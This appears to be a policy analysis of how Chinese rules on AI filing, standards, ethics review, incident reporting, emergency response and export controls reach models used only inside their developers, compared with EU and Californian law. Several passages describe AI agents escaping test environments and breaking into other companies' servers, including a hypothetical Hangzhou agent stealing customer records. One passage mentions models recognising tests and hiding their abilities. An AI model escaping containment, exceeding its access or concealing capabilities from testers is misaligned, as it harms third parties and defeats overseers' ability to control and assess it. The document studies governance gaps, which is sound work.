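The security guidelines that TC260 released on 1 July 2026 fit internal use more closely, because they are for individuals and organisations that deploy and use agents. They cover the assessment, deployment, operation and retirement of an agent, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. They would therefore cover an AI company that runs its own coding agent, even if it has no outside customers. The guidelines are advice, but the company would still be bound by the cybersecurity, data and privacy laws they refer to.

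Four weeks later, TC260 again addressed services with outside customers. According to USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026), it published draft guidelines on how agents interact, meant for agent service providers and companies that supply tools. The July guidelines on deployment and use would therefore be more relevant to a developer with an unreleased agent. Even their advice on retiring agents could be useful in a laboratory, where an old prototype may still have working passwords after its engineers have moved on.

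## Rules that begin when a service is offered to the public

The Interim Measures, China's main binding rules on generative AI, require a company to file with CAC before offering a chatbot to the public. They took effect in August 2023. Whether they apply depends on who can use a model, not on how capable it is.

### What Article 2 covers

Article 2 applies the rules to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content "to the public within the territory of the People's Republic of China", in the translation by the law firm Han Kun (2023). According to the official Chinese text, the article exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering a generative AI service to the public in China.

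The exemption covers both developing and using a model, so it applies to a company that is still training one and to a company whose engineers already write all their software with one. It sets no limit on the model's abilities or on how many employees use it.

The draft that CAC published in April 2023 had no such exemption, but it probably never covered a purely private model, although the wording left room for doubt. Han Kun's comparison of the two Chinese texts shows that the draft already tied developing and using generative AI products to serving the public in China. AGORA's English translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), is broader than the Chinese. It applies the draft to the "research, development, and use" of these products as well as to public services, which would have brought a laboratory under the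 rules as soon as it started work. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, read the draft as reaching beyond services for the public.

CAC and the other issuing agencies removed the doubt by deleting "develop" from the opening sentence and adding the exemption. Han Kun explains in its Chinese commentary that the agencies were responding to public comments. The change made models cheaper to develop and reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI to make their own staff more efficient. Zou and Zhang connect the change to the government's wish to spread the technology. They cite the law professor Wang Liming, who argued that the greatest danger for China was falling behind.

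The companies that needed reassurance in 2023 were mostly customers of AI developers, such as a firm whose staff might use a chatbot to draft reports. But the exemption applies equally to a developer that uses its strongest unreleased model to build its next model.

Other Chinese rules on AI services have similar limits. CAC's December 2025 draft on humanlike AI covered products and services offered to the public in China. The deepfake rules go a little further and also cover companies that supply the technology behind somebody else's online service, according to Han Kun's 2026 survey of Chinese AI rules. A developer with no users of its own may therefore have to file, but only if its technology supports such a service.

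### How filing works

Article 17 requires filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials apply it to ordinary chatbots and image generators, including those that customers reach through an API (a connection that lets one program use another). *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, gives the most detailed account of the filing process. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 and heard that some products meant only for businesses might also require filing.

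A company usually starts with algorithm registration, which is older than the rules on generative AI. The company reports what the service does, where people will use it and what type of algorithm it runs on, and submits a self-assessment. The lawyers considered this largely a formality.

For a public chatbot, officials then expect a second, much harder filing for the model. The company submits a report on its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates test accounts so the provincial internet regulator can try the model before launch. Some lawyers said CAC had handed the testing to outside agencies.

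If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, perhaps several times. One lawyer said a company could not really fail but could be stuck in this cycle for a long time. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices did their own tests or only passed the documents to Beijing. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 filing records, puts the usual wait at two to five months.

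Scholars have disagreed about whether filing amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said many companies only had to register their assessments. Sheehan thought filing worked more like licensing, because officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's findings support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots, since the regulator can keep a model offline until its developer changes it.

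After approval, the company must display the model's name and filing number in its product. If the company finds the model producing illegal content, it must stop the output, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. Bit Wise also heard that CAC stays in touch with companies after launch, much as it does with social media platforms.

In August 2024, 190 models had completed filing. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245 services, according to CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 products had completed a simpler local registration for products that call on a model already on file. Many products still break the rules. The law firm Merits & Tree reports that by July 2026 CAC's enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products. That is over six times the number on the two lists combined, although the campaign also covered violations other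 than a missing filing.

### What the tests measure

The recommended national standard on generative AI, which took effect in November 2025, shows what companies have to prepare for. It defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public. The table gives the standard's main numerical tests, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

| Subject | Minimum sample | Result needed |
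|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Personal information in training data | 1,000 items, or 10% of the data containing it | Consent or another legal basis for every item |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
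| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last test is meant to stop a chatbot from passing by refusing to discuss anything sensitive. It must include questions about China's political system, history and culture.

Of the standard's 31 risks, eight concern prohibited content such as separatism, pornography and harmful false information, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations, including disclosing others' trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy. The remaining two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine and finance.

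None of the 31 is a dangerous capability, such as a model's ability to break into a network, deceive testers or copy itself. A request for malware might count as a request for illegal content, but the examiner would record only whether the model answered it. The model answers questions without any tools, so the tests reveal little about what it would do as an agent, and one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have passed them by giving acceptable answers.

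The pass marks would also be unsuitable for such dangers. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, which may be tolerable for offensive text because other filters can catch some of it. But a model that broke out of its test environment once in 1,000 attempts and attacked a company would score 99.9% and pass, despite the harm to that company.

Some of the standard's technical requirements are more relevant. Companies must look for backdoors in their models and for security flaws in the software used to build them. They must also separate the computers that train a model from those that serve its users. But this separation is meant to prevent data leaks and improper access. An assessor checks that the barrier exists but does not test whether the model can get through it.

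TC260 included more extreme risks in an earlier version of the requirements, published in February 2024 and translated by CSET in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). According to Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, TC260 told developers in that version to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. That version contained no tests for these abilities, and the draft national standard from May dropped the passage. In September, TC260 included similar dangers in the first version of its advisory framework, which companies don't have to satisfy before a launch.

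Developers run the standard's tests themselves, and Bit Wise reported that almost none had hired an outside assessor. The standard does not call for attempts to trick the model into misbehaving.

The regulator's own tests may be harder. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, reported that provincial offices often wanted better scores than the standard requires. It advised clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000. Officials could also use their test accounts to look for hacking ability, but they do not publish what they test. Bit Wise's contacts all expected content to come first, but they said so two years before the escapes of 2026, and CAC may have widened its tests since then.

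### What the trigger leaves out

The Interim Measures do not cover a model during training unless its developer intends to serve the public. For developers who do, some requirements affect their work long before launch. Under the standard, for instance, they should filter all data before training begins. But Qian notes that a developer has to finish the model before submitting it for review, so officials see the records only afterwards. If a model showed alarming hacking ability halfway through training, the Interim Measures would not require the developer to stop or to tell anyone.

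These rules do not cover a finished model that only the developer's staff use, even if they depend on it every day. Review can itself create a period of internal use, because engineers are free to use the model while their company waits two to five months for approval to release it. Qian adds that military research and overseas operations are also outside the filing system, so a Chinese model could have a million users abroad without any filing in China.

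An unreleased model is harder to notice when its developer already has a weaker public model in the register. The register lists families of models, and most new versions do not get their own entry. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, for example, share one. After an important update, the company is supposed to repeat its own safety assessment, but the standard does not define "important". The register shows that DeepSeek has filed, but not how capable its latest public version is or whether it has a stronger one it has not released.

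Developers often use a strong model to write training material for a weaker one, and the standard requires records of training data that a company has produced itself. An attentive official might learn from those records that a stronger, unreleased model exists, but not what else it can do.

A company with an exempt model must still obey other laws, including those on cybersecurity, and ethics review rules may also apply to its research.

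### Can the regulator simply ask?

Filing may give CAC more influence over unreleased models than the text of the Interim Measures suggests. A large developer has regular contact with officials and needs CAC's goodwill for its next product. If CAC asked what the developer was testing internally, the developer would have good reason to answer even if no rule required it to. CAC could also delay a public product until it was satisfied about a model the developer had not released.

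Bit Wise suggests that filing could be used to govern the risks of frontier models. Much of what that would require already exists, since officials know the main developers and are used to trying models before the public does. According to Qian, dozens of cities also offer companies 500,000 to 5 million yuan for each filing.

This kind of influence works only if officials ask the right questions. The Interim Measures do not require a developer to volunteer that it has an unreleased model, and an official who has spent years checking chatbots for political content may not know what to ask about an agent's network access. Officials are also busy. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that CAC was struggling with the number of filings, and the total has since grown more than sixfold.

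A developer with no public product in China would have little contact with CAC and little to lose from a delay. L-Squared, an anonymous technology worker in Beijing whom Bit Wise cites, argued that even companies that file with CAC could hide training data that broke the rules. Hiding a model that officials had never seen would be easier still.

CAC has not announced any case in which it used the filing process to examine a model meant only for internal use. It may have done so privately, but private requests leave other developers unsure what the regulator expects of them, and the practice could end when an official changes jobs.

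### The gap in Europe and the United States

Rules that start with a public launch are also common outside China. Kwon and Casper examined European and American rules and found three weaknesses in how they cover internal deployment. It is often unclear whether the rules apply, assessments at fixed moments cannot keep up with systems that change constantly, and regulators do not know which internal systems exist.

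The European Union's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which can include internal deployment. It exempts research and testing before a system enters service, and systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that a company using AI to speed up its commercial work should not qualify for the scientific exemption. The Act's rules for general-purpose models mention only models placed on the market, but a recital, which helps to interpret the law, closes much of that gap. If a developer builds its model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as on the market.

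California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, explicitly covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large frontier developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks from that use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". They must review those assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. They must also send the state a confidential summary of the internal risks every quarter. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and say whether internal use was involved.

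| | China's Interim Measures | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used only by its developer | Exempt | Probably covered in most cases | Covered for large frontier developers |
| What the regulator must learn about it | Nothing | The developer's general safety framework, and serious incidents | Quarterly risk summaries, and critical incidents |
| What happens before a public launch | Filing, with tests by officials | The developer writes a detailed report on the model | The developer publishes a report on the model |

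China's Interim Measures are therefore unusual mainly in how clearly they exclude internal use, which leaves little room for dispute. In Europe, a lawyer could argue about where the boundary lies, and in California about the meaning of "extensively", which the law does not define.

The difference is smaller in practice than it appears in the table. California receives summaries written by the companies, without the underlying test results, and the law gives officials no independent way to check them. European regulators get the detailed report only when a model goes on the market. For public models, China is stricter than California in one respect, because its officials try the model themselves and can delay its launch.

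American laws also differ from one another. New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but also requires large developers to register with the state, so officials at least know which companies to watch. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 would let the federal government demand a developer's code and model weights. But its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the developer made the model available to others, which is close to the Chinese position.

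Kwon and Casper discuss two other ways to decide when rules should start. The rules could depend on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This would cover an internal coding agent, but the regulator would have to trust the company's description of it. Or the law could limit how much computing power a company may use to run a model before an assessment. Such a limit is easier to check, but it could miss a dangerous model that a company runs only briefly.

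## Rules that can reach a model that is never released

A developer that never releases its model does not have to file it under the Interim Measures. But China's rules on research, computer networks and emergencies can still apply to the developer.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou runs an unreleased agent on its own research cluster, a group of linked computers. Its engineers give the agent difficult programming tasks. While working on them, the agent gets out of the cluster, breaks into a server belonging to a delivery firm in Wuhan and copies customer records, which nobody at the company asked it to do.

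### Ethics review before a project starts

The Hangzhou company's duties began before its engineers built the agent. On 20 March 2026, MIIT and nine other bodies adopted trial measures on the ethics review of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*, and published them in early April. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes a full translation. The measures cover AI research, technological development and other activities in China that may pose ethical risks, for example to public order or to life and health, even if the public will never use the result.

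Every company, university or research institute that does such work must set up an ethics committee. The draft had required this only "where conditions permit", but AI Safety in China reports that the ministries removed the phrase. An organisation whose committee cannot do the job must hire an outside service centre, which local authorities or ministries supervise. Some high-risk projects need a further review by experts whom the government convenes.

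In Hangzhou, the head of the agent project would apply to the company's own committee. The application must describe the algorithms, data, testing methods and expected uses, and include a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five members must attend the meeting, and the committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. The committee must consider whether users can control the system and intervene in it, whether the system can cope with extreme situations, and whether the logs are good enough to trace what happened. These are sensible questions about an agent, and a careful committee would also ask how the engineers had cut the cluster off from the internet.

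A less careful committee might never reach that point. Someone at the company must first recognise that the project poses the kind of risk that needs review. If the risks seem no greater than those of daily life, two committee members can approve the project under a simplified procedure. The company must ensure its committee works independently, but members may still hesitate to delay their employer's most important project.

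The committees also have a political task. CSET's translation of the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, explains that they were to confirm that a technology did not endanger human lives or undermine the Party-led social order. A committee could spend most of its time on the political task.

### Would outside experts see the agent?

An annex lists three kinds of development project that need expert review:

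- systems joining humans and machines that significantly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models, programs and systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise society
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve risks to safety or personal health

The list covers highly autonomous systems only in risky settings. An agent that controls a chemical plant would clearly count, but it is less clear whether a coding agent on a research cluster would. The drafters probably had physical danger in mind, since they mentioned safety together with health. But *anquan*, the word for safety, can also mean security, and officials could argue that an agent able to break into other companies' systems is a security risk wherever it runs.

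The item on public opinion might cover the agent more easily. If the agent runs on a general-purpose model that can also write persuasive articles, the company has developed a model capable of influencing opinion, even if its engineers use it only to write code. The annex refers to what a system can do, whether or not the public has access to it.

The Hangzhou company could avoid this review if it planned to release the agent. Article 26 lets a project skip expert review if it is already subject to filing or a similar procedure that includes ethical requirements. A company that files a chatbot might use this exception, but the Hangzhou company could not, because its agent is exempt from filing.

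If the agent is on the list, the company has to apply to the provincial authorities, whose experts have 30 days to respond. It must also register the project on a national platform and report on it every year. Officials would then know before the break-in that the agent existed, how it was supposed to work and what the company planned to do in an emergency. If the agent is not on the list, the company only has to register its committee and submit an annual report on the committee's work. Officials might learn very little about the agent from this.

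Geopolitechs compares the system to the regulation of medicines, because a committee can suspend a project that it has already approved. The comparison fits the listed projects best, since the company's own committee approves all the others. Even for listed projects, follow-up reviews may be six months apart, and a developer can make an agent much more capable in that time. The project head must promptly report any change in the risks, but would first have to recognise that, for example, an agent's new skill at hacking changes them.

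After the break-in, the project head would have to tell the committee promptly, and the committee could suspend or end the project. The measures do not set a deadline in hours for this report. Their 72-hour limit applies only to reviewing urgent projects during events such as public emergencies. For a listed project, a significant change in risk requires a new review and a new application to the government's experts, so officials would learn of it then. For other projects, the measures do not require the committee to alert the government after an incident.

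Much of the detail is still to come. CAICT and another standards institute plan to write standards on risk assessment, committees and the skills reviewers need, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT, which is under MIIT, may also open a review service centre, which could let it see some projects that never become public.

### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

China's legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The law's AI clause calls for risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight, and supports using AI in cyber defence (Zhang, Kodama et al., *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

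The clause does not distinguish between public and non-public models, but it requires very little. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, treats it as a statement of principle that places no direct duty on companies. The clause would not require the Hangzhou company to tell anyone about its agent. Regulators could still cite it later to justify a more detailed rule, and that rule could apply before a model's public launch.

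### Reporting a break-in within hours

CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, are much more specific. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that the underlying duties come from existing laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy. The measures add a common reporting procedure with deadlines and severity levels.

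The *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* (CBL Translations) apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one. This includes owners of private networks, so the Hangzhou company is covered even if it has no customers. The Procedures define an incident as an event that harms a network, a computer system or its data and has a bad effect on the country, society or the economy. The cause can be a software fault or a human attacker.

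CAC divides incidents into four levels. The table gives some of the thresholds for the upper three, from Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025). An incident reaches a level if it passes any one of that level's thresholds, and an incident that passes none is "general", the lowest level.

| Level | People whose personal data leaked | Direct economic loss | Complete outage of critical infrastructure |
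|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relatively major | Over 1 million | Over 5 million yuan | Over 10 minutes |
| Major | Over 10 million | Over 20 million yuan | Over 1 hour |
| Particularly major | Over 100 million | Over 100 million yuan | Over 6 hours |

Operators of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, have one hour to report an incident to the department that supervises them and to the police. Central government bodies have two hours to report to their own cyberspace office. Everyone else has four hours to report to the provincial branch of CAC, which must pass the most serious cases to Beijing within another hour. Latham & Watkins expects an operator's deadline to run from when it becomes aware of the incident.

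If the agent copied the records of two million customers, the delivery firm in Wuhan would have four hours to inform CAC's branch in Hubei province. It could send the basic facts first and explain the cause later. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, it would have to submit a full report on the causes, the damage and who was responsible.

Suppose instead that the agent copied 40,000 records and caused 300,000 yuan of damage. That would be a general incident, and lawyers disagree about whether the firm would have to report it. AnJie Broad's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025) notes that the official reporting website has no option for general incidents, which suggests that they may be exempt, though a cautious company might report them anyway. Latham & Watkins thinks companies must report incidents at every level. The wording in CBL Translations supports an exemption,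 because it requires reporting for the three levels above general. Officials might therefore never hear of a small break-in, even if it was the first sign that an agent could escape.

### Does the developer have to report too?

The measures do not explain what the operator of an attacking system must do. The official form, which AnJie Broad translates, asks for the organisation where the incident occurred, and the report should include clues about the attacker. The drafters evidently had victims in mind. The Hangzhou company could argue that the incident happened in Wuhan and that its own cluster was working normally.

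That argument would be weaker if the agent had damaged the company's own systems while getting out, as OpenAI's agents did when they compromised parts of OpenAI's research network. The company might then have an incident of its own, but it would still have to judge whether the damage affected society or the economy, and perhaps whether the damage passed one of the thresholds.

Reporting would probably be the safer choice. CAC may reduce or waive penalties for an operator that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan and reported on time. If a late, false or missing report leads to serious harm, the operator and the managers responsible face heavier penalties. Operators must also report suspected crimes to the police immediately. It is unclear whether a break-in that no human intended is a crime, but the delivery firm would not know it was unintended, so it would probably call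 the police.

The two companies may also learn about the break-in at very different times. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion before OpenAI had begun to investigate. Similarly, the delivery firm might report an unknown intruder while the engineers in Hangzhou still thought their agent was doing its programming tasks. A four-hour deadline would then be of little use, because the only people who could identify the attacker would not have noticed anything.

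If the server were in another country, its owner would usually not have to report under the Chinese measures. The Hangzhou company might not have to either, because harm to a foreign firm would not necessarily affect Chinese society or the economy. The planned incident channel with the United States could matter in such a case.

These measures would not have warned officials beforehand, because they apply only after some harm has occurred. If the agent had reached the internet and then stopped, the company could reasonably conclude that there was no incident to report. An earlier regulation on network data can apply before harm occurs. Latham & Watkins explain that organisations handling such data must report within 24 hours if they discover risks in network products or services that threaten national security or the public interest. But an agent that a company uses only internally may not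 be a "product or service". A flaw the agent had discovered in widely used software would fit the regulation better than the agent itself.

### Emergency law and the 2025 national plan

If the agent that broke into a delivery firm had instead caused a national emergency, such as by shutting down part of the power grid, the authorities could have used the Emergency Response Law. Zhang and colleagues explain that this law divides the authorities' work into four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then monitor for signs of one and issue warnings. Once an emergency begins, they contain it and rescue people, and afterwards they rebuild. They have used this scheme for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics.

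In February 2025, China added "artificial intelligence security" incidents to its national emergency plan, in a list of areas that need monitoring and prevention, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks, which they define as events causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. But the list also includes network data security, and most data leaks cause no deaths, so the inclusion of AI is weaker evidence of this than it may seem.

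The government has been slower to build a system for controlling AI risks than to call for one. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that China should establish technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was still calling for China to quickly establish a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

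TC260 has at least advised companies on all four phases, in its September 2025 guidelines on emergencies in generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They cover AI-generated cyberattacks and recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, which might have caught the Hangzhou agent while it was probing the delivery firm's server. But the guidelines are only advice, and TC260 wrote them for companies that provide a service.

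Zhang and colleagues do not identify any deadline in the emergency law or the national plan for an AI developer to report an incident. In practice, the Hangzhou company and its victims would depend on the cybersecurity deadlines. Zhang and colleagues also do not describe any existing system through which the emergency authorities would have learned about the agent beforehand.

### Using emergency law against catastrophic risk

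Zhang and colleagues argue that China could fill this gap with frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits to testing its models for dangerous abilities and to taking specified precautions when a model reaches a given level. The Hangzhou company, for example, might test its agent's hacking skills every month. If the agent broke into a simulated company network without help, the engineers would have to disconnect the cluster from the internet before running the agent again.

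Deciding on the levels and precautions in advance would belong to the prevention phase, and repeating the tests would belong to monitoring. The researchers compare the tests to seismic monitoring, which gives early warning of earthquakes. The comparison is useful but has a weakness. Unlike an earthquake, a model may recognise a test and conceal what it can do, a risk TC260 has itself warned about.

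The researchers mainly propose that filing include a safety policy and tests for catastrophic risks. CAC could, for example, require developers to run Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests on new frontier models and report the results. This would be fairly easy to introduce, since companies already prepare documents and test results for CAC. But it would not apply to the Hangzhou agent, which never goes through filing.

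Officials could still learn something about unreleased models from the policy, which would have to list several levels of dangerous ability beyond those of the model being filed, and the precautions planned for each. If the Hangzhou company also had a public chatbot, CAC would know from the chatbot's filing how the company intended to handle a much more dangerous system, but not necessarily that it had already built one.

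The researchers also suggest measures that depend less on a public launch. These include direct lines between developers and the authorities for disclosing incidents, and suspending internal as well as public access to critically dangerous models. They also want the authorities and companies that rent out computing power to work together to look for AI systems copying themselves without permission. The search would not help much in Hangzhou, because the company owns its cluster and no outside supplier is monitoring it.

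A future AI law could require safety policies whether or not a developer files a model. That would be the most direct way to cover the Hangzhou agent, but it would take longer than changing the documents CAC asks for. Zhang and colleagues also accept that safety policies work best against dangers people can foresee and measure, and that companies checking themselves may report too little. Even a good policy might not stop an agent from escaping through an unknown flaw during a routine programming task.

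### Models that the government runs for itself

Government offices also use models that the public cannot access. In October 2025, CAC and the state planner issued guidelines on large AI models in government, translated in CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2026). They list 13 uses, including drafting documents, analysing surveillance footage and helping law enforcement officers find evidence, and encourage departments to explore AI agents.

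For common tasks such as drafting, government departments should use only models that have been tested on the market and filed with CAC. For specialised work such as law enforcement or predicting market risks, they may train their own models. Such a model could remain entirely inside the government.

Departments should thoroughly test a model's algorithms, outputs, settings and vulnerabilities before launching it. They should also keep logs, audit them regularly, prepare for emergencies and report incidents. For an office tool, "launch" can mean the day officials start using it, so testing may have to come before any internal use. The Interim Measures do not require this of private companies.

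If a central ministry had been running the agent that broke into the delivery firm's server, it should have tested the agent before using it, though the guidelines do not list the ability to attack other systems among the things to test. If the break-in counted as a reportable incident for the ministry, it would have had two hours to inform its own cyberspace office. Provincial authorities should also keep a single register of the computing resources, models and data that government bodies use. A province that did this would know which models its departments had, but CAC has no comparable list of private companies' unreleased models.

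The guidelines are a "work orientation and basic reference", so they are less binding than the incident reporting measures. But the government can restrict its own use of AI without waiting for a law. Zhang and colleagues report that when OpenClaw spread through companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators quickly restricted it at government agencies and state-owned enterprises. China's national computer emergency team had warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data.

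Much less is public about military and intelligence models. CAC and the planner leave AI in classified systems to the national secrecy authority, and CSET's translation gives no details of its requirements. The Central Military Commission's science and technology commission was one of the ten bodies that issued the 2023 general measures on ethics review, which the AI measures build on. Its involvement suggests that some military research may undergo ethics review. But CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* shows that work involving national security or state secrets must follow the relevant laws and regulations, without explaining what these require for AI.

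Cybersecurity incidents that involve state secrets also follow separate reporting rules. If the agent had escaped from a military laboratory, the delivery firm in Wuhan could still have to report the theft of its customers' records within four hours. The public rules do not show whom the laboratory would have to tell, or whether anyone outside the armed forces would have tested the agent before it escaped.

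## Proposals and company policies for models held back from release

Some of the clearest Chinese proposals for keeping powerful models from the public came from an expert roundtable on open-source AI, which the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court convened in May 2026. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) draws on the court's own account of the discussion, dated 24 May.

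At the roundtable, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed regulating technology in three tiers. Developers would file basic, general-purpose open-source technology with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Core technology that affects national security would in principle stay closed or be opened only within strict limits.

Cheung and Wang describe the top tier as restricting the most sensitive models to domestic use, but Chen's wording allows several outcomes. A company could keep the weights secret and still sell access to the model. It could instead share the weights with a few Chinese banks and ministries, or it could let nobody outside the company use the model. The model would be non-public only in the last case.

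The proposal has no legal force. The Supreme People's Court can bind lower courts by issuing judicial interpretations, but this was a roundtable discussion, and Chen spoke as a scholar. Cheung and Wang name several prominent legal experts who have also argued for tiers, including Zhou Hui, who led the drafting of the Model Artificial Intelligence Law. By late July, the state media channel Yuyuan Tantian was explaining the idea to a national audience. Cheung and Wang conclude that Beijing is "converging on" tiered governance, but acknowledge that it remains a conversation among scholars and in Party media. The second description fits the evidence better, because no ministry is known to have adopted Chen's tiers.

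Another scholar, Huang Li, wants the government to keep a list of models that developers may not open-source. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find flaws in computer systems. The criterion on computer flaws could cover nearly every strong coding model. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes Z.ai's GLM 5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. Unless a regulator set a limit on how much help a model may give, Huang's list would end the open release of China's best models.

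Both proposals apply when a developer wants to publish a model. A company that never intended to publish its model would not have to submit it for assessment, however dangerous the model was.

### The Commerce Ministry's meetings with developers

On 7 July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The discussions included unreleased models, according to a later Reuters story carried in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that the options went as far as barring public release.

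These meetings give stronger evidence than the roundtable did that Beijing has thought about non-public models, because a ministry can act on its ideas. They also show that officials know companies have such models. But the officials focused mainly on who abroad could get hold of a model, rather than on what it might do inside the company that built it.

In June, the US Commerce Department had barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of the models' hacking abilities, then lifted the ban after about three weeks. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from another American think tank, presents the Chinese discussions as a similar move. The Chinese ministry considered simple licences for weaker models and closer control and monitoring for stronger ones. It also discussed tougher criminal penalties for distillation,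 in which a company copies the abilities of another company's model by training its own model on the other model's answers.

RANE adds that officials considered restricting the funding of AI start-ups and making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak Chinese model technology. These measures would mostly protect Chinese technology from foreigners. Penalties for theft would give developers another reason to guard their weights, which is also useful for safety.

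Graylin and colleagues report that the heads of Chinese laboratories told Western visitors in July that the government had not pressed them to close their models. Both accounts could be true, since a ministry can ask companies for their views on export limits without telling them to stop publishing models, and executives may not want to describe such a conversation to foreigners.

### The export controls of October 2026

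On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they wanted to ban or restrict. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, according to the Commerce Ministry's announcement (2026). The public could comment until 15 November.

The ministries proposed to ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict the other 26. Xinhua reports that the ban would cover technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, while AI-assisted searches for software flaws would only be restricted. The ban would also cover agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, and large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

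Whether the controls apply to a restricted model depends mainly on whether the technology moves from China to another country. The table follows a Commerce Ministry spokesperson's explanation to Xinhua.

| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Installs it on computers abroad | Counts as an export |
| Installs it in the company's own cloud abroad | Counts as an export, but may get an automatic licence |
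| Publishes it as open source | Automatic licence |
| Lets foreigners use it through an API, website or app | Not covered |
| Keeps it in China for its own staff | Not covered, because nothing leaves the country |

The draft export controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so they are more likely to apply to a model's technology if its developer has never published it. By contrast, the Interim Measures apply to public services and exempt internal use.

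Suppose a developer wants to run an unreleased coding agent in its own data centre in Malaysia. If the agent contains restricted technology, the developer would have to apply for a licence. The Commerce Ministry would then learn that the agent existed, even if it approved the application almost automatically. The developer would not have to tell the ministry anything if it ran the same agent in Hangzhou, although the agent could break into somebody else's server equally well from there.

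The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports they have already begun. Registration covers the sale of technology to foreigners, licences for its use abroad, and cases in which a foreign owner takes control of it. On the form, companies mainly state who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and what it is worth. This binding duty can apply to a non-public model, but the ministry would learn about the transaction and not necessarily about the model's dangerous abilities.

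### Safety, secrecy or trade?

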